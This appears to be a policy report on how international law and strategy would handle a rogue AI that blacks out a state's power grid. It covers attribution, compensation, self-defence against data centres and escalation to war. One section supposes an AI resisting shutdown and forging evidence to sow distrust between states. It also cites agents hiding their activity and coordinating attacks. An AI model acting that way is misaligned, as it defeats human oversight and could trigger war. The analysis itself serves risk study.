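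Even if the defence succeeded, State A would have to stop the AI as soon as it could, and Article 27 leaves open whether State A must pay for material losses. State B has less need of the defence because diligence requires only reasonable efforts. State A would not need it at all for a private company's AI whose conduct was never attributable to the state.

### Paying without fault: the Cosmos 954 precedent

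States could instead agree to pay for certain accidents regardless of fault, as they have for spacecraft. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. "Launching state" includes the state that launches the object, the state that arranges the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used. If there are several, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

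On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about 6 million under the 1972 Liability Convention and general international law, and complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it or answered its questions about the satellite promptly and fully. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million in full settlement, without admitting liability in the agreement.

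A similar rule for AI would let State C claim compensation without proving that State A ordered the blackout or regulated its company badly. State A could pay without confessing to an attack. If State C could identify the model anyway, State A would also have less reason to hide the accident, because it would owe the money whether or not it admitted what happened.

But a satellite has a launch site and a small number of launching states, while an AI can have a builder, an operator and several hosts in different countries. Governments would have to decide which of those countries pays. If the builder's country always paid, it could owe damages for every misuse of an open-weight model it could no longer recall. The Convention also defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, so governments would need to decide whether a new treaty covered a power cut that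 stopped factories but broke nothing.

Compensation without fault might also let a guilty state treat payment as the price of an attack, unless the treaty left State C free to pursue evidence that the state ordered it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, outlines a global system of AI compensation and accountability, but acknowledges that rivalry between states developing AI is in tension with the collective action the system needs. The Soviet payment is some evidence that a rival will pay, though the sum was small and nobody disputed where the satellite came from.

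### The three-level attribution framework

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for attributing AI-initiated cyber operations at three independent levels. These levels differ from the technical, political and legal attribution that Chen and colleagues define, because all three levels are meant to support legal responsibility.

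| Level | What must be established | A private company's rogue AI | State A's military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A system under the state's effective control carried out the operation | Not met, though the model came from State A | Disputed, because State A had lost control |
| Operational | A record identifies the unit or commander who set up and activated the system | No military record exists | A record of the spying mission may exist, but State A may keep it secret |
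| Command | The commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use | There is no commander | Depends on what tests had revealed |

The framework could stop State C from concluding that State A's president ordered the blackout just because of where the model came from. But it would often leave State C without an answer. Malik and colleagues apply it to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside US infrastructure, and in all three cases the public evidence satisfies neither the operational nor the command level. Finding no record of an order for the blackout would not clear State A.

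The operational level may also be too demanding. Under Article 4, State C must show that a state organ acted, but it need not produce a document naming the responsible unit. If courts adopted the framework as a strict test, a government could benefit from keeping poor records.

The command level concerns individual criminal liability. Malik and colleagues note that in the Blaškić case the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected negligence as a basis for punishing commanders. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court allows a broader "should have known" standard, but a fast-moving AI might give a commander no warning. State A could be responsible even if no officer was criminally liable.

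Malik and colleagues also propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that could affect civilian infrastructure. This would create a record outside the executive before anything went wrong. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could receive such a notice under existing law. Even then, the notice would be secret, so State A would have to decide to share it with State C.

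### A proposed treaty rule for autonomous cyber weapons

Nayak and colleagues draft a treaty rule under which a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would answer for harm the system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing that it had enough control when it deployed the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

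The control score runs from 0 to 1 and has five weighted parts: understanding the system (0.25), predicting its actions (0.25), being able to override it (0.30), having time to intervene (0.10), and auditing it later (0.10). The required score is 0.7 × *π* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*), where *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. If *R* is 15 and the target is certainly civilian, the required score is 0.98.

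None of the 11 past cyber operations assessed scored above 0.66. A hypothetical, carefully governed defensive system scored 0.91, but three AI raters gave it only 0.80 to 0.82. The weights and the value of *R* are illustrative, but on these figures State A could not use the exception for an attack on a purely civilian power grid.

The draft rule has a more serious problem when an AI goes rogue. It covers harm within the authorised parameters, so State A could argue that an agent sent only to spy had left those parameters when it attacked the grid. Article 7 already makes a state answer for officials who exceed their orders. Unless the drafters extended their rule to AI systems that exceed their authorised parameters, it could give State C less protection than existing law.

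## May a victim use force against AI infrastructure in another state?

State C has a weak legal case for bombing the data centres in State B, and almost none if State B is trying to help. International law bans force between states, with few exceptions. To claim self-defence, State C would have to show that an AI can commit an armed attack, and that a victim may respond on the territory of a state that attacked nobody. Governments disagree about the second point even when the attackers are human.

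### The Charter rule

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other's territory or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that defends itself must report to the Council immediately.

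Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if peaceful measures would not stop the attack. It is proportionate if the defender uses no more than is needed to stop the attack, so State C could not black out State B's cities in revenge.

State B can also give its consent. If it invites State C's specialists to disable the machines, State C needs no theory of self-defence.

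### From the Caroline to Islamic State

In 1837, private American citizens used a steamer called the Caroline to help rebels in British Canada. British forces crossed into the United States and set fire to the ship, killing two Americans. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such a raid was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate, and he did not accept that the facts met that standard.

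The raid became the standard precedent for the unwilling-or-unable doctrine. Under this contested doctrine, a victim may use force against attackers on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if the state will not or cannot stop them. *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012) traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which let a country at war act against enemy troops in a neutral country that failed to remove them. The United States made a similar argument when it attacked North Vietnamese forces in Cambodia in 1970.

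After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence, although al-Qaeda was not a state. The United States demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and went to war when they refused. In 2011, US forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without warning the Pakistani government, because American officials feared a leak.

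The doctrine got its widest support during the war against Islamic State, which held much of eastern Syria and was attacking Iraq. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that Syria's government "cannot and will not" confront the group's safe havens. Britain, Canada, Australia, Turkey and Germany also reported military action in Syria to the Council as self-defence. In its letter, Germany argued more narrowly that Syria did not control the area from which the attacks came.

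Deeks complained that hardly anybody had explained what "unwilling or unable" meant, and proposed factors for judging it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles the same year. Under these principles, a victim need not ask for the host's consent if it has a "strong, reasonable, and objective basis" for thinking the request would seriously weaken its defence, for example by warning the attackers.

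### The case against the doctrine

The International Court of Justice has never accepted the doctrine. In its 2004 opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, it rejected Israel's reliance on Article 51, partly because Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks. In 2005, it ruled against Uganda, which had sent troops into Congo and said it was fighting rebels based there. The Court found that Congo was not responsible for the rebels' attacks, and said it had "no need to respond" to arguments about whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could justify self-defence.

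In a position paper sent to the Security Council, Mexico (2025) argues both rulings confirm that self-defence applies only to attacks by states, including attacks by armed groups for which a state is responsible. Deeks reads the Congo judgment as leaving open whether self-defence also applies to attacks for which no state is responsible. The wording favours Deeks, but State C would still be asking the Court to approve self-defence against such attacks, which it has twice declined to do.

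Mexico also argues that the doctrine is vague enough for strong states to use against almost anyone, and that "non-state actor" can mean any group a government dislikes. It denies that other governments have consented by staying silent. States reported self-defence to the Security Council at least 78 times between 2021 and January 2025, but the UN does not circulate these reports to all its members, and small delegations lack the staff to find them. Mexico says a minority of states, all of which have used the doctrine, have kept the subject off the agenda of the UN committee that reviews the Charter.

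Three counts give a rough idea of where governments stand. Chachko and Deeks compiled a list in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (2016) and later updated it. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) sorts the statements governments made at a UN meeting in February 2021. *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, gives a later total.

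| Count | Support | Unclear or in between | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chachko and Deeks | 13, of which 3 only implicitly | 10 entries, one of them a group of Arab states | 6 |
| Just Security | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Lieber Institute | About 13 | Most states are silent | Names Brazil and Mexico as fierce opponents |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 meeting covered the broader question of force against non-state groups. Chachko and Deeks also list a state as a supporter if it has ever used the argument. They include Russia because it struck Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002. In 2021, however, Russia said a victim must ask for the host's consent if the host is doing all it can and is open to cooperation.

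The United States supports the doctrine, while China said in 2021 that force against non-state groups abroad requires the territorial state's consent. If an AI attacked American hospitals from a Chinese data centre, the two governments would disagree about the law as well as the facts. China would contradict its 2021 position if it bombed a data centre in another country without that country's consent to stop a rogue AI.

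Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, thinks that counting the states that support the doctrine is only partly relevant. If states accept that a non-state group can commit an armed attack without any state's involvement, the host need not have done anything wrong for the victim to use force on its territory. The law already excuses some acts against innocent states in emergencies. This reasonably answers the objection that the doctrine makes no legal sense, but not the objection that too few states have agreed to it.

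A recent strike also divided the doctrine's supporters. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a compound in Doha, Qatar, used by Hamas leaders taking part in ceasefire talks. The Security Council condemned the attack, with American support. A lawyer who had defended the doctrine for over two decades concluded in Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar* that Israel had failed its test. Qatar was plainly able to expel the leaders, and Israel had apparently made no recent demand that it do so.

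Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, warn that governments may start to treat mediation as sheltering the enemy, and that weaker states would suffer most. Similarly, if State B left the AI's machines on for a day so that engineers could study them, State C might see that as protecting the AI.

States that use the doctrine also decide for themselves whether it applies. A former Pakistani law minister argued in *Kabul* (Dawn, 2026) that Pakistan may strike militants in Afghanistan because Afghanistan is unable and unwilling to stop them, but that India may not strike in Pakistan because Pakistan is both able and willing to do so.

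### Can an AI commit an armed attack?

The harm has to be serious enough to count as an armed attack. At the 2021 meeting, the Netherlands said that an armed attack must have a certain scale and effects and be more than isolated incidents. The United States takes the unusual view that any illegal use of force is enough. A blackout that killed hospital patients would arguably be an armed attack, at least if a state had ordered it. One that only closed offices for a day probably would not be, and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would not.

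It is harder to say who the attacker would be. Deeks uses "nonstate actor" for any non-state entity capable of an armed attack. A rogue AI could fit that definition, but her examples, which run from terrorist groups to single individuals, are all people. State C would be asking other governments to extend self-defence from attacks by states to attacks by armed groups, which many have not accepted, and then to attacks by software.

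The Court's 2003 Oil Platforms judgment makes this harder. During the Iran–Iraq war, the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The judges ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it. They ruled this way partly because nobody had shown that the missile was aimed at that particular tanker, or that a mine that had hit an earlier ship was laid specifically to harm American vessels.

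If an armed attack requires an intention to harm the victim state, the blackout may not be one, because nobody intended it and it is unclear whether an AI can intend anything in the legal sense. But Article 51 does not mention intention, and when the Court considered intention in the case about mines, it was weighing evidence against a government. Unlike a mine, which floats until something hits it, the AI found its way into State C's grid and switched off substations. Self-defence is also meant to stop harm, and State C needs that just as much when the harm is accidental. No court has decided whether intention is required, so State C could argue that it isn't but shouldn't count on winning.

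State C's position would be stronger if the AI belonged to State A's armed forces, because the blackout would then probably be State A's own act. That would support using force against State A, but would not by itself show that State C could lawfully bomb State B.

The attack must also be under way or about to happen. Once power is back and the AI is contained, most supporters of the doctrine would say that State C has lost its right to use force. The Netherlands would allow for some honest doubt about whether an attack has ended or only paused. The United States goes further, arguing that once self-defence has lawfully begun, a state need not show that each later strike prevents an imminent attack.

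### Is State B "unable" if it needs 48 hours?

Deeks's factors were written for guerrillas and terrorists, but State C could put the same questions to State B.

| Factor | What State C should ask | State B in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or cooperation | Will State B work with State C? | Probably, since it gains nothing from the attack |
| Nature of the threat | What could the AI do before State B stops it? | Unknown, but worse if it is spreading |
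| Request and time | Has State C asked and allowed a reasonable time? | State B may know nothing until State C calls |
| Control and capacity | Can State B's officials reach the machines? | Yes in a commercial data centre, less surely if the AI keeps moving |
| Proposed means | Would State B's plan stop the attack? | Isolating the machines might, but a letter to the customer would not |
| Earlier dealings | How did State B respond to past requests? | A record of ignoring them counts against it |

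Suppose State B says it needs 48 hours to find the machines and disconnect them without shutting down the hospitals that use the same data centre. Deeks would give State B a reasonable time, judged by how soon more harm is likely. She argues that a victim should accept the host's plan when in doubt, and that the plan need not promise complete success. The United States made a plea similar to State B's in 1842, telling Britain that their border was so long that neither country could suppress every outbreak "in a day".

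A host with a credible 48-hour plan therefore counts as able in most circumstances. Just Security reports that Austria takes an even stricter view and would allow force only where the host has no authority or effective control over the area. State B's government clearly has both.

State C should also compare the 48 hours with the time a strike would take. If it needs 36 hours to locate the building and prepare an attack, bombing would prevent only 12 hours of blackout. If each hour of blackout does one unit of damage and the bombing itself would do 30, State C should wait. If the AI were instead three hours from opening the gates of a dam, State C might not have to wait for State B, but its bombers would probably also arrive too late.

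If State B refused to help and State C struck, State C might have to stop as soon as State B agreed to help. The Lieber Institute examined six interventions in which countries other than the United States relied on the doctrine. Five supported the view that force should end once the host is again willing and able to act. In the Caroline case, British forces withdrew and left further enforcement to the Americans.

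### Would a strike stop the AI?

A strike that does not help stop an attack is hard to call necessary. Generous and colleagues warn that once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computers or energy, even physical force may no longer work.

Suppose the AI is running in ten places and State C has a 0.9 chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A surviving copy could spread again, and State C would have bombed up to ten buildings in several countries.

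Even if bombing didn't stop the AI, destroying a building that holds most of its computing power might slow it enough for engineers to secure the grid. But State B can cut the building's power and network connections instead, which would do much the same without killing anyone. Bombing would also destroy logs that State C needs to find out who set the AI running.

A commercial data centre serves many customers who have nothing to do with the attack. Just Security's article on the Doha strike would limit force under the doctrine to people and objects directly connected with the armed attack. That limit might allow State C to disable particular machines, but it would not easily justify destroying the building.

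### Steps short of force

State C can almost certainly block traffic from State B at its own borders, because governments may take unfriendly measures that break no obligation. It would still have to check its trade and telecommunications treaties. Blocking all traffic could shut out State B's investigators, so a narrow block on the AI's known addresses is better. State C can also ask cloud companies to close the accounts the AI is using.

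A cyber operation that wipes the rented machines in State B probably falls below the threshold of force if it destroys only the AI and its files, but many states would call it a violation of State B's sovereignty. If State B has breached a duty to stop the harm, State C may be able to justify the operation as a countermeasure. Deeks (2013) applied the unwilling-or-unable test to cyber conflict. In its example, to act against Hezbollah in Turkey, Israel would need Turkey's consent or a finding that Turkey was unwilling or unable to suppress the threat.

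If State B has done nothing wrong, State C's best argument is necessity, under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and a state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity.

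The Commission's example is the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil after other measures failed, and no government protested.

Necessity fits the case of a rogue AI better than self-defence does, because State C need not prove an armed attack or identify anyone to blame. Wiping 40 rented servers to restore power to a country might well qualify if State B's officials could not be reached and nothing else would work in time. The plea would fail if State B was about to switch the servers off, or if the operation would also erase State B's hospital records. It could also fail if State C had neglected the grid's security.

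Bombing is harder to justify as necessity. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside. The ban on aggression is the usual example. Some lawyers have argued that small uses of force might escape this limit, but that argument would be hard to apply to a missile strike on another country's data centre.

### When State C strikes the wrong country

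If State C bombs State A because it thinks State A ordered the blackout, but the AI acted on its own, State C is responsible for the strike. There is little law on such mistakes. A strict reading of Article 51 allows self-defence only against a real armed attack, so a mistaken strike is unlawful however careful State C was. Under a more lenient reading, an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation.

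In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and governments including Britain, France, Japan and Brazil seemed to agree. The United States later paid the victims' families without accepting liability.

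Marko Milanovic tentatively supports a limited defence for states that must react without time to deliberate. The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes, whereas State C would have had days and would have to show that it used them well. In the earlier worked example, State C's analysts ended with a probability of only 0.2 that State A gave the order. A government that bombed State A on that evidence would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

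Courts have not set a numerical threshold. They would probably judge State C on what it knew at the time and whether it asked State A for an explanation. State C might owe compensation even for a reasonable mistake.

State C might also have left the decision to its own AI, such as an automated system that returns fire. Whether State C acted reasonably would then also depend on how it built and tested the system. A careful government would train it on good data, hire hackers to attack it and test it against other automated systems before giving it weapons. A government would now struggle to call a clash between two such systems unforeseeable, though it might have done so ten years ago.

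A state can also be responsible for causing another state's mistake. Suppose State D secretly corrupts the data used to train State A's armed underwater drones, and the drones then sink one of State C's cruise ships. State A may have a defence if it took reasonable precautions against tampering. State D's position is worse if it could foresee that the drones might fire on another country's ships. If State C believes State A's account, it has no need to strike State A, so State A has another reason to contact State C early and share its logs.

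### Sabotage before any attack

Some strategists would threaten AI projects that have not yet harmed anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, going as far as strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter states from making such a bid.

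The proposal is based on the fear that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not its owner could control it. Ten copies of a rogue AI would be difficult to destroy, which is a good reason to prefer acting while there is only one.

The law offers little support for such sabotage. No armed attack has occurred, and even most supporters of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine require an attack to be at least imminent. Mexico rejects preventive self-defence altogether, and points out that the 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement have long rejected self-defence before an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors are predicting how states will behave, so they could be right even if the sabotage would be illegal.

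Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that satellites can detect. Sabotage of an AI project would have to happen before any attack, and each state would have to judge for itself when to act, even though much of the progress that matters is in software that outsiders cannot see. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks and prompt its owner to hide and disperse its computers.

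Generous and colleagues worry that even a few months' lead in AI could tempt a rival to strike. They note that nobody knows how a state would react to an attack on its AI infrastructure, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. They recommend that governments agree on norms for this in advance.

Threats of sabotage would also make misattribution more likely. If governments expect their rivals to tamper with AI projects, State A may blame State C when State A's own AI malfunctions by accident. Sabotage might even cause a loss of control, for instance by damaging the systems that monitor a model. If State C had threatened State A's laboratories before the blackout, State A would have reason to believe that State C had planned any later strike on them all along.

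## How could a rogue AI start a war between states?

A rogue AI could do damage that one government blames on another, starting a war that neither wanted. No cyberattack has yet led to such a war, and there are good reasons to think one is unlikely in ordinary times. The danger is much greater if the AI gets into military networks when two states are already close to fighting.

### Catalytic war

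A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party sets off. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined that an ambitious government might try to start one in the hope of rising in the world after the strongest powers had destroyed each other, or that a desperate government losing a war of its own might try to drag a great power in on its side.

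Kahn was writing when strategists were debating the "Nth country problem", or what would happen as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many people thought it unworkable. The third party would have needed a bomb, a way to deliver it unseen, and confidence that nobody would trace it.

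The political scientist James Johnson (2021) argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that a third party no longer needs nuclear weapons to provoke a nuclear war between two states, because it could manipulate the information their governments rely on. In one of his fictional scenarios, a group attacks two rival states' computer networks and makes each think the other is responsible, and one of them strikes first. In another, false reports about the movement of mobile missile launchers flood social media during a crisis, and the state that believes them attacks.

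Johnson cites a real case from 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister believed a fabricated news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter ended there. Johnson accepts that his scenarios could end the same way if investigators expose the deception in time or the accused state can reassure its rival privately.

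The third parties in these scenarios are people using AI as a tool. A rogue AI could have the same effect without planning to start a war. In the invented case, the AI switches off State C's substations for reasons that have nothing to do with State A, but State C's officials assume that State A did it for political reasons.

### Would an AI start a war on purpose?

An AI might also set two states against each other deliberately, to divide or distract the people who could stop it. Kahn's desperate government is the nearest human equivalent. An AI with almost any long-term goal has some reason to avoid a shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. State C needs State A's engineers to shut the AI down, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted cooperation with China for the same reason. An AI that could keep the two countries from cooperating would therefore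 gain time.

Sowing distrust might be easy. The AI could leave files in the style of State A's hackers, or forge a message in which a State A general takes credit for the blackout. AI agents have already shown some of the necessary behaviour. The OpenAI agents that took over a German website in 2026 shared ways to hide their activity, and hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

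But starting a war requires much more than hiding from administrators. The AI would need to pursue the plan for days, predict what two governments would believe, and produce forgeries that survive expert scrutiny. None of the known incidents of 2026 involved a political aim like this.

War would also endanger the AI. Unlike Kahn's third party, which could watch from a safe distance, a rogue AI runs on computers that may be in the countries at war and that need electricity, cooling and network connections. Governments preparing to fight would isolate networks and might bomb data centres. If investigators discovered the forgery, as they did with Olympic Destroyer, the two states would have a new reason to work together.

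RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, including through nuclear war, according to The Sociable. An AI could still do great damage if it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Causing extinction is far harder than starting a single war, so the study is only modest evidence that an AI would struggle to start one.

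A rogue AI seems more likely to try to spread distrust between states than to try to start a war, because distrust is easier to create and safer for the AI. That distrust could still lead to war by accident. If the AI could have planted the files that point to State A's generals, State C should treat them as weaker evidence than it would after an ordinary break-in.

### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

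The American political scientist Barry Posen used the term "inadvertent escalation" for nuclear use that grows out of the normal conduct of an intense conventional war. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes it from deliberate escalation, in which leaders use nuclear weapons as part of a strategy, and from accidents, such as a launch after a misunderstood order. In 1982, Posen gave the example of a war in the far north of Europe. NATO would have hunted Soviet submarines there to protect its shipping, but this might have threatened the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Moscow could then have feared losing those missiles and used them first.

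Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side crosses a line it did not know about or did not mean to cross. A rogue AI could cross such a line, and a state that was not in the conflict could be blamed for it.

A rogue AI is most likely to start a war between states whose nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which the nuclear policy scholar James Acton calls entanglement. The same satellites may watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and the same communications network may carry orders to both kinds of forces. Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that a conventional attack on shared systems could look like preparation for a nuclear one.

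Suppose the rogue AI breaks into the data link of one of State C's early-warning radars while looking for spare computers. State C's officers might think that State A is blinding them before a first strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". They might also fear losing the systems they would need to limit their losses in a nuclear war, and feel pressure to use them while they still can, a period Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". A third, familiar danger is that a state attacks because it expects its weapons to be destroyed if it waits.

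This can happen even if nobody damages the radar. Spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way, so the victim may not know which it has found. Acton warns that governments could misinterpret cyber espionage. A rogue AI's intrusion is even harder to interpret because nobody chose the target, so State C would be looking for a military purpose that didn't exist.

Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear command systems are very difficult to access remotely, so a rogue AI would probably not reach the launch controls. But it could cause alarm by reaching a much less secure system, such as a civilian telephone network that a radar station depends on.

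The risk of war also depends on how a state's networks are laid out. Schneider argues that inadvertent nuclear use is most likely when nuclear and conventional forces share a few large hubs, because an attack on one hub can disable both. If they share many small connections instead, one attack does less harm, but the complexity makes accidents more likely. Many small connections used only by nuclear forces would be the most resilient and the most expensive. Schneider considers attacks that corrupt trusted data the most dangerous. If State C noticed that a rogue AI had changed its radar records, it would therefore worry more than if the AI had deleted them.

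Entanglement is probably increasing, and SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, says that more appears inevitable. Its examples include Spider Web, the June 2025 operation in which Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack on entangled forces need not start a nuclear war. But Russia knew who had attacked and why. Three Russian experts write in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* that politicians and officers underestimate the danger because they believe escalation would be deliberate. Officials who believe this would also look for a plan behind the blackout.

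### From a blackout to a strike

Suppose States A and C are nuclear-armed rivals in a dispute over a strait. The rogue AI that blacked out State C's grid also breaks into a telecommunications company to get more computing power, and the link to an early-warning radar fails.

The intrusion would have little military effect if the radar had its own generator and a second line that did not pass through the company. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* recommends analogue backups for essential services because software cannot take them over. State C's civilian engineers could also warn the air force immediately that the grid and telephone network are failing, so that officers see the lost radar link as part of a wider breakdown.

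Next, State C's analysts become suspicious when they find State A's model in the telephone network, and they ask who would benefit from a blind radar. They might reach a different answer if they first checked what else the AI had broken into. If it had also taken over computers at a university and a supermarket chain, the radar link was probably only one of many systems it could reach.

State C's president then has to decide whether to raise the alert. Moving missile launchers out of their bases and sending submarines to sea would protect them from a first strike, but it would also look like preparation for one. State C has less need to do this if it is confident in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the president knows that enough submarines would survive, for example, the launchers can stay in their bases. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial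 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly argues that states with confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems.

State A's satellites detect the launchers leaving. Its leaders know they ordered no attack, so they may think State C is using the blackout as a pretext for war. They put their own forces on alert, which State C thinks confirms its suspicion. State A could break the cycle by staying at normal readiness for a few hours while it explains what it knows, but it would need a reliable crisis line to do this. If the AI has also broken into State A's military networks, restraint becomes harder because each government has evidence against the other. This would resemble the double-sided attack Johnson describes, except that no attacker would have planned it.

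Either side might then strike. State C could fire conventional missiles at the cyber headquarters it holds responsible. If the same site relays orders to State A's nuclear forces, State A may fear that a nuclear attack is coming. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that states have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten.

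At that point, peace may depend on someone doubting the warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Horowitz worries that officers who trust an AI warning system too much would be less likely to question it, or that governments might remove officers from the process altogether.

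The table gives illustrative probabilities for each step in calm times and in a crisis. Each probability assumes that the AI has broken in and that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| State C suspects State A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| State C raises its alert | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| State A raises its alert | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One of them strikes | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| All four steps (the product) | 0.006 | 0.115 |

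Each probability in the crisis column is at most four times its calm equivalent, but the overall risk is about 19 times as high because the probabilities are multiplied together. For the same reason, halving the probability of any one step halves the risk of a strike. Governments can therefore work on whichever step is easiest to prevent. For example, arranging separate power and telephone lines for a radar station may be easier than building trust between rivals.

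### Experiments on retaliation

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and changed the settings to show resolve. The machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an adversary's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate.

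This was a single exploratory game about weapons that governments had deployed on purpose. Its clearest lesson for the blackout is that if State A goes on alert by giving its air defences more autonomy, to show that it will not be bullied, it also leaves itself less time to discover that the crisis is a mistake.

Survey experiments are more reassuring. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 1,000 people for a 2019 study of how Americans would respond to different kinds of attack. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported that many would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as a conventional attack such as an airstrike. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin) summarises the study as finding that the public supports retaliation less against cyber operations than against physical ones with the same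 effects.

An experiment can show this only if it varies the weapon and the damage separately. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, describes a survey that did this with nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant. The attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the attack caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Researchers could then compare, for example, support for retaliatory air strikes after a deadly cyberattack and after a deadly bombing.

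The reluctance has limits. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American deaths greatly increased support for air strikes after a cyberattack. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans about varied hypothetical attacks and found that respondents supported retaliation in kind. According to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), people chose harsher responses as the harm grew, and billions of dollars in economic damage also led to calls for severe retaliation. A blackout of several days could cause both deaths and enormous economic losses.

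Doubt about the culprit also restrains people. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found less support for retaliation when attribution was less certain, though the effect depended on who the suspect was. Hedgecock and Sukin found that the certainty and timing of attribution mattered most for escalation. After an attack by a rogue AI, this restraint could fail, because a laboratory might identify State A's model with near certainty within a day, and the public could easily take that as certainty that State A's government was responsible.

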